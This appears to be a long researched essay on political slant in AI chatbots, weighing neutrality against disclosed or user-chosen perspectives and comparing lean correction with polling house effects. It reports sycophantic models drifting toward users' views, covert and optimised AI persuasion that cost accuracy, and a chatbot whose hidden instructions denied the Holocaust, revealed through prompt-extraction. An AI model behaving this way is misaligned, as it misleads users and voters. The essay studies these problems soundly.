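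An advisor can keep its opinions to itself without claiming to have none, just as a doctor can avoid telling her patients how she votes without claiming to have no politics. This reticence therefore need not be a retreat from Anthropic's position in 2024, when it objected to training models to profess that they had no opinions. But reticence does make an advisor's slant harder to detect. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, listeners learn an advisor's perspective from the opinions they hear, so a user who hears none has less evidence of which way the advisor's emphasis leans.

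### How the answers look to readers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford tested whether Americans see chatbots as neutral. They put 30 political questions, on subjects like school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, to 24 language models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that the researchers asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot and used some of their suggestions.

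Respondents compared answers in pairs. Grimmer told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they judged whether one answer was more biased, whether both or neither were biased, and in which direction. The researchers averaged these judgements into a score for each model, with negative numbers meaning a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents saw a Democratic lean in its answers on 27 topics and no lean on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw a Democratic lean on six topics, a Republican lean on three and none on 21.

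On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI came second, although xAI's owner, Elon Musk, promotes its Grok chatbot as an alternative to "woke" AI. The average ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run in which Grok came out furthest to the left. Republicans saw more of a leftward lean than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a leftward lean in three of the five major models in that run.

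Respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Democrats and Republicans each gave answers slanted toward their own party higher marks than other people did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks to answers that respondents had scored as unslanted.

When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, respondents found the new answers both less biased and better. Liking an answer therefore can't be the only reason people call it "unslanted". On the death penalty, the answer from a Google model told to be neutral included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

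Respondents may also have mistaken unwelcome facts for slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think this is unlikely, because most of their questions were about values and people in both parties saw the slant.

An advocate of disclosed slant could fairly reply that nobody in this study saw a label stating an answer's slant. Respondents preferred neutral answers to slanted answers from an unknown source, but they might have felt differently about an advisor that had disclosed its slant. A preference for neutral answers also doesn't mean that people learn more from them.

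The study also suggests a practical problem for maximum equal approval. No developer can survey thousands of people about every answer, so it would need a model that predicts their approval. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see an answer as biased. Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as theirs are too expensive to run regularly. For now, a developer could check its chatbot's answers on a sample of topics and hope that its answers on other topics are similar.

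### Small leans and large audiences

Defenders of neutrality object to a shared slant even if each user can discount most of it, because what remains doesn't cancel out when an election adds up votes, as independent errors largely do. If a million people each remove 60% of a 5-point slant, their average error is still 2 points, while independent errors of 5 points would average out to about 0.005 points.

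*AI's Political Architecture* recounts that the Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required US radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. Frequencies were scarce, so regulators didn't trust the market to give Americans access to all the relevant arguments. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing partly that people now had many sources to choose from. The case for neutral chatbots is likewise stronger if a few companies supply most of the advice. But critics of the doctrine said it led broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects, and a developer anxious to seem neutral might make its chatbot avoid them too.

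The argument also depends on how much chatbots influence people. In early 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss politics with one of three language models (*Hidden Persuaders*, 2024). The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, only to have a conversation and include their "own subjective thoughts". According to Stray, the conversations made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. He notes that this is more than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote that November. Part of the effect may have come from the models' choice of topics, which mostly favoured Biden. They brought up the pandemic and health care even more often with Trump supporters.

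*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with newer models. Respondents spent three minutes discussing a policy proposal with a model that leaned liberal or conservative on that issue, then said whether they supported it. A control group answered without a conversation. The researchers concluded that the models' leanings influence users' attitudes.

Models can move people further when somebody instructs them to. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards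 him. In experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the models moved opponents of a candidate by roughly 10 points. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, though not all of it was accurate.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such models persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. They had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to persuade by as much as 27%. A model optimised for persuasion shifted people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those initially opposed. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

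These results are for deliberate advocacy, so Potter's 2 points are probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary lean. If 8% of voters consult chatbots, the share Pew found among adults, a 2-point shift among them would change a candidate's share of the whole vote by roughly 0.16 points and the gap between two candidates by 0.32. If 40% do, as other pollsters found, the gap would change by roughly 1.6 points. If disclosure led users to resist 60% of the influence, these changes in the gap would fall to about 0.13 and 0.64 points. A lean shared across chatbots could therefore decide a very close election now and a moderately close one if use grows.

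Stray warns against treating every shift in opinion as bias, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The argument from scale also counts against chatbots that try to be neutral but fail. Respondents in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study thought nearly all the models leaned the same way. If they are right, most current chatbots already push users in one direction without disclosing it.

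### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be truly neutral, for several reasons. The ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are also a position. Saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Even if a developer achieved neutrality, nobody could confirm it, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's real intentions are hidden.

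Their technical reasons are that the text used to train language models contains people's biases, and so do the judgements of the people who rate answers during training. Language models also produce their answers partly by chance, so one that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The objection about the spectrum applies to an advisor that recommends a moderate policy, but less to one that sets out the case for each side and recommends nothing. Random variation between answers also occurs in an advisor with a disclosed slant. Stray's test and Hall's surveys measure whether people think an answer is fair, rather than consequences or intentions. This is a weaker standard, but a developer can check it. The point about values holds, because a person who thinks tolerance is a mistake will not see a chatbot that aims for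 neutrality as neutral.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be "a matter of degree", and think developers should still try to approximate it. They propose eight techniques and compare them on utility (whether users get useful information), safety (whether the technique avoids harm), clarity (whether it is easy to interpret), fairness (whether it treats all viewpoints impartially), and user agency (whether users keep control over what they can find out). The table applies each technique to the tenant's question.

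| Technique | What the tenant would get | Where Fisher and colleagues think it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer about the cap | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as how the city regulates rents now | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views on the cap | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label on that answer | Safety, fairness |
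| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else, whatever the chatbot knows about her | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | A chatbot that shares her politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A slanted chatbot with a label on the whole system | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | A market in which chatbots lean in different directions | Safety, clarity |

System transparency is essentially the disclosed slant that opponents of neutrality propose. Fisher and colleagues count it as a way of approximating neutrality, but they warn that labeling a biased answer doesn't remove the harm it may do. Uniform neutrality would have prevented the drift in the tenant's example, since mentioning her grandmother would not have changed the answer. Its only shortcoming is that it wouldn't remove a lean that is the same for every user, so a developer would have to combine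 it with something like reasonable pluralism.

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what Stray has in mind, but it has drawbacks even when it works. Answers become long, and a tenant who wanted help with one ballot item may stop reading halfway through six perspectives on housing. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable, and the philosopher John Rawls, from whom Fisher and colleagues take the idea, deliberately left that vague.

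### Two sides where there is only one

An advisor that always presents two sides will sometimes have to invent one. Google quickly fixed the answer in which Gemini declined to choose between Elon Musk's memes and Hitler, but Gemini still gives two sides more readily than other chatbots. In June 2026, for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Washington Post reporter Schaul (2026) put questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study to the models behind several chatbots. Gemini offered both left-leaning and right-leaning positions in more than 90% of its answers. It did so even when he asked whether the country should conquer foreign land to gain resources, a policy that no other model gave a reason to support.

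Hall wants chatbots to state conclusions when the evidence is overwhelming, and wants developers to document when a system does this and when it defaults to neutrality. This works for factual questions, at least in principle. But evidence alone can't settle moral questions such as whether conquest is acceptable, so developers must also decide when people agree enough on values to treat a question as closed.

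A threshold might help developers decide when an AI advisor should present two sides of a question of values. For example, the advisor could do so only if at least 30% of Democrats support one answer and at least 30% of Republicans support the opposite one. The conquest question would probably fail this test, while abortion would pass. Using the same threshold for questions of fact would be a mistake, because a false belief doesn't become more credible when 30% of people hold it.

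Developers have to separate settled questions from open ones whether they aim for neutrality or choose a slant. Those who aim for neutrality are more likely to treat a settled question as open, while those who choose a slant are more likely to make the opposite mistake.

### Favour for the status quo

Neutral answers may also help whoever is already ahead. If the tenant's chatbot makes equally good cases for and against the rent cap and she remains undecided, she may well leave the ballot line blank or vote for no change, and the cap fails. Even a plain fact can have this effect. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and learns only that the current share is 30%. She may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

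Hall accepts that neutral chatbots could reinforce the status quo, and told Harrison that there is "no clean solution". He suggests that companies should decide which values they consider non-negotiable and where they are willing to be neutral. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one of the values people care about. She worries more about answers that harm people who are already vulnerable.

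Defenders of neutrality can answer part of this objection. A little-known reform benefits when an advisor presents the best case for it alongside the case for leaving things alone. It would probably benefit less from a chatbot that refused to discuss it or favored existing policy. The objection is strongest against refusal and avoidance, and weaker against answers that explain what each choice would change, including doing nothing.

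A developer can also test for the problem, for example by asking the chatbot about adopting a rent cap in a city that has none and about repealing the same cap in a city that has one. If the answers favour "no" in both cities, the chatbot leans towards whatever law is in force. The developer could then rewrite the chatbot's instructions and test again. This won't satisfy someone who thinks justice requires an advisor to side with the weaker party, because that person objects to neutrality itself.

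### Whether an unattainable aim still helps

A chatbot that aims for neutrality and falls short still serves users better than one with a disclosed slant if its lean is smaller than the part of the disclosed slant that users fail to correct for. Scores from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study give a rough idea of how much correction users would have to make. If a chatbot disclosed a lean of 0.17, the score for o3, users would have to correct for about 88% of it to end up as close to neutral as users who took answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.02, at face value.

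That comparison makes Gemini look slightly more neutral than it is. Its average combines topics that leaned towards the Democrats with topics that leaned towards the Republicans, and these partly cancel, so its lean on any one topic could be larger than 0.02. The scores also measure perceptions, which are only a proxy for the errors users would pick up. Still, o3 leaned on 27 topics and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine, so some models come much closer to neutrality than others. The experiment with neutral instructions also suggests that a developer can reduce a perceived lean without retraining the model.

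Stating the aim is not enough, though. OpenAI and Google both say they want balanced answers, but Schaul found that GPT-5.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. OpenAI could not reproduce this result and, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), has since retired the model from ChatGPT. The 80% figure probably exaggerates what ordinary users saw, because Schaul limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side. He also scored opposition to military conquest as a left-leaning position, which many conservatives would dispute. But Gemini gave both sides under the same word limit, so the limit can't fully explain the difference between the two models.

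Choosing a slant doesn't guarantee the intended result either. Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built its chatbot, Arya, with "Christian values and conservative principles". In Schaul's test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one. A user who believed Gab's description and corrected those answers for a conservative lean would have ended up further to the left than if she had never read the description.

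## The case for letting users choose among labelled perspectives

A developer could have its chatbot answer neutrally by default and let users who want a slanted answer choose from a list of labelled perspectives, so it wouldn't have to pick one position for everybody. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something similar in 2023. As Schaul reports, he said OpenAI would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that "neutral" means different things to different people, so the solution was to let users personalise it.

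The theory of biased advice offers a good argument for letting users choose. Ann, who leaned left, did better with a left-leaning source than with a neutral one, and a voter who leans right would gain just as much from a right-leaning source. A choice of slanted advisors can help both of them, which a single one can't. Andrew Hall told Harrison that offering models with different politics also "lowers the stakes", because no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone.

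### Hall's menu

In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall imagines a user who asks ChatGPT whether governments should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. She reads a balanced summary, then asks what she should think. Hall doubts that companies will keep refusing such requests, since users dislike refusals. The chatbot could instead guess her politics from her past conversations and quietly answer to suit them. Hall would prefer that it ask her to pick a perspective, such as LGBTQ+ rights or conservative social values.

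Hall built a rough web app to try this out. It sends the user's question to Google's Gemini with instructions to be neutral, which he adapted from the instructions behind Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. After reading the neutral answer, the user can ask for another from a political persona, such as a libertarian or a MAGA supporter. Each persona is a different set of instructions to the same model, with some recommended reading. One reader asked why the menu had no social democrat, green or old-school Republican. This is a fair complaint, because leaving out perspectives can slant the menu.

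Hall sketches three ways to build such a menu into a real chatbot. In the first, the tenant gets a neutral answer about the rent cap, followed by an offer to hear from, say, a free-market persona. This takes the least effort, but Hall doesn't know how many people would accept the offer. The second shows her slanted answers side by side, one making the landlords' case and the other the tenants'. She may find it tiresome to read both, and somebody has to decide which views to show. In the third, she chooses a persona before she asks anything. This makes the choice most explicit, but most of her conversations have nothing to do with politics, and she may later forget what she picked.

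Companies may not want to write the personas themselves, because a clumsy one could seem like a caricature. Hall suggests that they could work with political groups, which would approve the personas that represent them. They could also let anyone submit a persona, which would bring in more views but force the company to rank the submissions. Or they could write personas in-house from the speeches and writings of well-known politicians. A political group is probably the best judge of whether a persona argues as its members would. But it also has a reason to approve a persona that wins votes, and a label helps users much less when an advisor chooses its words to get a result.

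Meta is one of the companies that pay Hall for advice, and it has an interest in this question because it makes AI models. Letting users choose a perspective would arguably spare Meta from defending one set of political answers to everybody.

### Declared choice and silent inference

Hall objects to chatbots guessing a user's politics mainly because she can't see it happening. If the chatbot infers that she supports trans inclusion, it may give her the best case against restrictions and leave out the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted. Reading about them might not change her mind, but it would prepare her to talk to people who disagree.

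He also argues that guessing tends towards flattery, because people who ask about politics may be undecided, angry or just testing the chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after users found it far too agreeable. *AI Pandering*, an audit with simulated users who never stated their ideology, found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Memory can make this worse. In the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou describe a 2026 study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people. For three of the five models tested, agreement rose most when the model received a condensed profile of the user.

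Declaring a preference makes the slant visible, but the AI still has an incentive to please the user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that values both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, and so tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A sophisticated user can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but she still learns less because the AI's answers respond less to the truth. If a clearly labelled free-market persona would say "vote no" whatever the evidence, its answer gives her no information. A good persona would therefore keep its values fixed but base its forecasts on the evidence.

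### Pluralistic alignment

AI researchers study a related problem called *pluralistic alignment*, which means training or instructing AI systems to represent people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.

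| Form | What the model does | Example answer when the tenant asks how to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | "Supporters expect the cap to keep tenants in their homes. Opponents expect it to discourage building. Others would rather subsidise poorer tenants directly." |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has specified, here a free-market one | "Vote no. The cap would help people who already have a flat, but give builders less reason to add more." |
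| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | "No" in 55 of 100 conversations and "yes" in 45, if 55% of the city opposes the cap |

Hall's neutral default resembles the Overton form, and his menu resembles the steerable one. The distributional form suits other purposes, such as testing a survey on simulated respondents. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes its goal as:

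P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_M is how often the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is how often people in group g give it. A model could meet this goal perfectly and still be a bad advisor, because it would reproduce the city's disagreement in its answers to a single person. The tenant would get "no" on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday, just as she did from the drifting chatbot.

The other two forms also have difficulties. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. A careless definition of "reasonable" produces false balance, so they suggest that models also state how much support each answer has. Steering risks stereotyping the perspective. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a change in a model's answer doesn't show that the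 model represents a perspective faithfully. For example, a free-market persona that only adds the word "freedom" to a generic answer doesn't represent free-market economists. A developer could check a persona by asking people who hold the view whether it argues as they would.

Building AI systems that present a range of views seems to be getting easier. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several models trained on particular communities and needed another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present the range of views by itself.

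### Chatbots sold with a politics

Some companies already offer chatbots with a declared political identity, though usually without a neutral default. Gab's Arya is the best documented. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, has promoted it as the only model that consistently lands in the "right-wing quadrant" of a political test. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars* (2025), a *New York Times* report, also describes Enoch, a chatbot for the same audience.

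The labels are unreliable. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes in 2025, asking each question three times. Arya scored furthest to the right, which supports Torba's description, but it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search, the chatbot on President Trump's Truth Social, scored as left-leaning on both quizzes even though it cited conservative outlets.

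Arya's result also depends on the test. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, half of Arya's answers in Schaul's later test gave only left-leaning arguments. In the quizzes, Arya had to pick from a list of answers, while Schaul let it write a short answer. Gab may also have changed the model in the months between the tests. In either case, a user can't tell from the label "conservative" what she will get when she asks for advice in her own words.

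A political label can also hide falsehoods. Gilbert (2024) reported in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that Gab's chatbot Arya listed its instructions when people used prompts designed to reveal them. They included believing that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated and opposing vaccines. Nobody could infer these instructions from Gab's promise of "Christian values and conservative principles", and many people who share those values would reject them.

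Little is known about how many people use such products. In July 2025, Gab let users of the social network X summon its chatbot by tagging it in a post. According to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*, people tagged it in more than 92,000 posts over the next few weeks, and it replied to about 56,000. People had tagged Grok in more than 44 million posts since March, and its head start of several months explains only a small part of the gap. The Gab figures omit people who use Gab's own site and include people who tagged the chatbot to mock it. The Antisemitism Research Center called the chatbot a "fringe tool", although Torba claimed that it was becoming more popular.

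### Whether people choose advisors that agree with them

The main danger of a menu is that people will pick the advisor that shares their politics and stop hearing from the others. Hall raises this worry himself. Sethi and Yildiz showed that audiences can separate even without political disagreement, but a menu of political labels would make such separation much easier.

When offered a choice, many people pick a chatbot that matches their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 293 Americans a choice of two chatbots for checking news headlines. The researchers listed the news outlets each would use, such as *Mother Jones* or Breitbart, without calling either chatbot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

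Party also affects which mainstream chatbot people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. The gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid people for accurate answers, so paying for accuracy did not stop the sorting. People also returned to a previously preferred model 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Half the participants saw the models' brand names and half saw neutral labels. The paper's estimates imply that about 77% of choices were repeats with brand names and 65% without. Brand names may therefore strengthen attachment, but people also became attached to models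 without seeing their names.

People also trust a chatbot more when it shares their views. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports five studies of 3,293 people in the United States and Germany, in which conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more and liberals trusted liberal ones more. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 British adults each discuss a topic, such as taxing the rich, with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Participants rated the chatbot as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion.

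These findings seem to conflict with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's, in which both parties rated neutral answers highest. Hall thinks this is because people favour neutral answers on reflection but enjoy agreement in the moment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supports this explanation. After 500 people talked with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

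### A comparison with partisan news

Partisan news raises the same worry. Törnberg and colleagues cite extensive research showing that people often prefer news sources they agree with and judge information in a partisan way. He and colleagues note that people tend to pick fact-checkers who confirm what they already think. So letting people choose among chatbots wouldn't create a new habit, and a voter who already relies on one partisan channel might lose little by adding a chatbot that agrees with it.

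But a chatbot can change in response to its audience, in private and without an editor deciding that it should. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, and on average they moved towards their own audiences. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences could grow as each model attracted users who shared its slant and was trained on their feedback.

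This shows what could happen, since real audiences are less lopsided than 90 to 10. With gentler training, the copies differed on less than 4% of questions. Developers can also prevent most of the divergence. When Törnberg and colleagues replaced separate feedback with feedback from the whole population, disagreement between two copies of a small model fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. This suggests that a persona on a menu shouldn't learn from the ratings of the people who choose it, because its label would gradually become out of date.

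### Whether people learn less from advisors that agree

Hall says that like-minded chatbots leave people less informed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people prefer such chatbots. Eder and colleagues found that people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, even though they rated it as less persuasive. Part of this difference may be a statistical effect, because people who give an unusually strong opinion on one survey tend to give a milder one on the next. The finding also doesn't show that people became better informed, since the chatbot that disagreed could have been wrong.

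The study by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring learning, because its headlines were either true or false. In another experiment, 412 people checked headlines with both chatbots in turn. Correct verdicts from either chatbot led people to trust true headlines more and false ones less. Disagreement with the chatbot's politics reduced this effect mainly for true headlines that favoured the other side. So people can learn facts from an advisor whose politics they disagree with.

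Users can also end up less well informed if they choose a chatbot that shares their politics but is less accurate. The right-leaning chatbot labelled 80–86% of true headlines correctly, against 88–91% for the left-leaning one. When either chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. A conservative who picked the right-leaning chatbot was therefore somewhat more likely to end up misinformed. The difference in accuracy came at least partly from the outlets each chatbot could search, so a developer could reduce it by giving every chatbot the same evidence.

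### Showing opposed advisors together

Defenders of choice can reply that a menu can still show people more than one side. Hall's side-by-side design shows two opposed answers, and his prototype gives the neutral answer first. Even a user who always picks the same persona would then see the other case. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which proposes research on chatbots with several voices, cites evidence that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, partly because they see it as less biased than a person. That advantage might shrink once the chatbot carries a political label.

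Consulting a second advisor with the opposite slant could improve Ann's vote. Suppose she consults both the left-leaning and the right-leaning source, and their errors are independent. Her best strategy is to vote right only if both recommend it, which raises her chance of voting correctly from 68% to 70%. A second left-leaning source would raise it only to 68.4%. Two independent neutral sources would do almost as well as the opposed pair, at 69.6%.

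Personas are unlikely to be that independent, though. Hall's all run on Gemini, so they share its information and its mistakes. If Gemini misses the rent cap's exemption for new buildings, neither the free-market persona nor the tenants' persona will mention it. Opposed chatbots from different companies would be a better check, but the tenant would have to ask each one separately.

The effort required of users may decide whether any of this works. A side-by-side display roughly doubles what the tenant has to read, and half of it argues against her. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks it had shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, but they rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Those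 users hadn't chosen to hear opposing arguments, and people who do may be more patient. Still, a company that makes the opposing answer compulsory risks losing users to one that doesn't. If the answer is optional, it will mostly reach people who were already curious about the other side.

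## Can a known lean be subtracted? What polling shows

Labelling a chatbot "free-market" helps only if someone then adjusts for the lean. Election poll aggregators, who average many firms' polls, routinely make this kind of adjustment. They estimate each firm's house effect (its consistent lean toward one side) and subtract it, and their adjusted average can later be checked against the election result.

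### Separating the lean from the truth

Firms that poll the same voters in the same week often disagree by more than chance would explain. Some telephone people and others recruit them online. They also word questions differently and make different adjustments so that their samples resemble the electorate. A firm tends to keep its methods from one poll to the next, so it tends to repeat its errors. The usual model is:

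poll result = true support + house effect + sampling error

The last term is the luck of who ends up in the sample. It changes with every poll, while the house effect stays.

In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), the political scientist Simon Jackman fitted this model to 66 polls that five organisations published before Australia's 2004 election. He gave each organisation a fixed house effect and assumed that support for the governing Coalition changed by a small random amount each day.

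Polls alone aren't enough to separate the truth from a bias of unknown size, as with the reports in Richard Suen's model. Jackman could separate them because he knew the election result. He set his estimate for election day equal to the Coalition's actual share, 52.74%, which let him work out the house effects. Galaxy's polls were almost exactly right on average. ACNielsen's were 1.1 points too low for the Coalition, Newspoll's 2.9, Roy Morgan's 4.9, and an online poll by the Australian National University 5.7.

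The polling organisations' errors did not cancel out, and the average house effect was −2.8 points. Jackman had assumed they would cancel out in a version he wrote before the election. With that assumption, the model would have put the Coalition's final share at about 50%, which implies a tie in an election the Coalition clearly won.

### Correcting before the votes are in

Aggregators publish their averages during the campaign, so they have no result to anchor to. They measure each firm against the other firms instead.

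Suppose firm A shows a party ahead by 6 points and firm B shows it ahead by 1. Over many polls, A's leads for this party have averaged 3 points above those of other firms, and B's have averaged 2 points below. The aggregator subtracts 3 points from A's figure and adds 2 to B's, which gives a 3-point lead in both polls. The firms' usual leans, called house effects, explain the whole 5-point gap between their original figures.

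Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, adjusts for each polling firm's lean. It calculates an average, measures how far each firm's polls sit from it, and adjusts the polls. It then recalculates the average from the adjusted polls and repeats the process until the figures settle. Firms with better records have more influence on the average used as the benchmark.

Silver Bulletin doesn't always subtract the whole house effect. For a firm that polls very often it removes close to 100%, but for a firm with only one or two polls it removes a small fraction. In other words, its correction share (k) depends on how much evidence it has about the firm. A standard statistical formula shows why this makes sense. If house effects have a standard deviation of h across firms, and a single poll has random error with standard deviation e, the best share to remove after n polls is:

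k = h²/(h² + e²/n)

With h = 3 and e = 4, k is 0.36 after one poll, 0.69 after four and 0.90 after sixteen. An unusual first poll may be mostly luck, so an aggregator who subtracted its whole deviation might be correcting for a lean the firm doesn't have.

Silver Bulletin also makes some use of labels. In its average of polls on which party people want in Congress, it initially assumes that a poll with a partisan sponsor favours the sponsor's side by about 1.7 points. As the polling firm publishes more polls, the measured house effect replaces this guess. A user could treat a chatbot's label the same way, but only if somebody supplied later measurements of its slant.

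*How to rig a polling average*, from G. Elliott Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers, shows how much the correction can matter. In June 2025, Morris ran his model of President Trump's approval rating on the same polls with and without correcting for house effects. With the correction, 44% approved and 53% disapproved. Without it, 45% approved and 52% disapproved, which made Trump's net approval 2 points better. The uncorrected average also turned negative in March rather than February.

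An uncorrected average can move when opinion hasn't changed. In early June 2025, Trump's rating briefly turned positive in the average kept by Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company that doesn't adjust for house effects. Morris attributes this almost entirely to a run of polls from right-leaning sources. An average of strictly non-partisan polls didn't move over the same days. Decision Desk HQ accepts that adjusting for house effects is valid, but argues that simple averages work well. With a simple average, the aggregator at least doesn't have to decide which firms should define the centre.

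### The error every firm shares

Comparing firms with one another can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every firm in the example overstates the party's lead by 3 points, on top of its house effect.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Published lead | 6 | 1 |
| House effect, measured against other firms | +3 | −2 |
| Corrected lead | 3 | 3 |
| True lead | 0 | 0 |
| Error before correction | 6 | 1 |
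| Error after correction | 3 | 3 |

The two corrected figures agree, but both are wrong by 3, and the correction has made firm B's figure worse. B seemed to lean against the party because it leaned towards the party less than its competitors did.

Shared errors of this size are common. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was about 3.5 percentage points, twice what most firms' stated margins of error implied. Those margins should include the true result 95% of the time, but for Senate polls they did so only 73% of the time.

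They then separated the error that all the polls in an election shared from the error that varied between polls. The shared error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. A 2-point error in one candidate's share means a 4-point error in the lead, because the other candidate's share is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Averaging more polls reduces their independent errors but not the error they share. If the shared error is 2 points and each poll's independent error is typically 3, the typical total error falls from 3.6 points for one poll to 2.2 for an average of ten and 2.02 for an average of a hundred.

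If the shared error always favoured the same party, aggregators could learn it from past elections and subtract it. But across 608 elections, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that the errors centred on zero, with no lasting lean towards either party. They find this unsurprising, because pollsters have strong reasons to notice and remove such a lean. The remaining errors are those nobody could predict from the last election.

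### Subtracting the last election's error

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviews the polls after each presidential election. Its *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that the polls' error on the national popular vote was the largest in 40 years. National polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.9 points on average, and state polls overstated it by 4.3. Polls erred in the same direction whatever their interviewing or sampling method, so comparing firms would not have exposed the problem.

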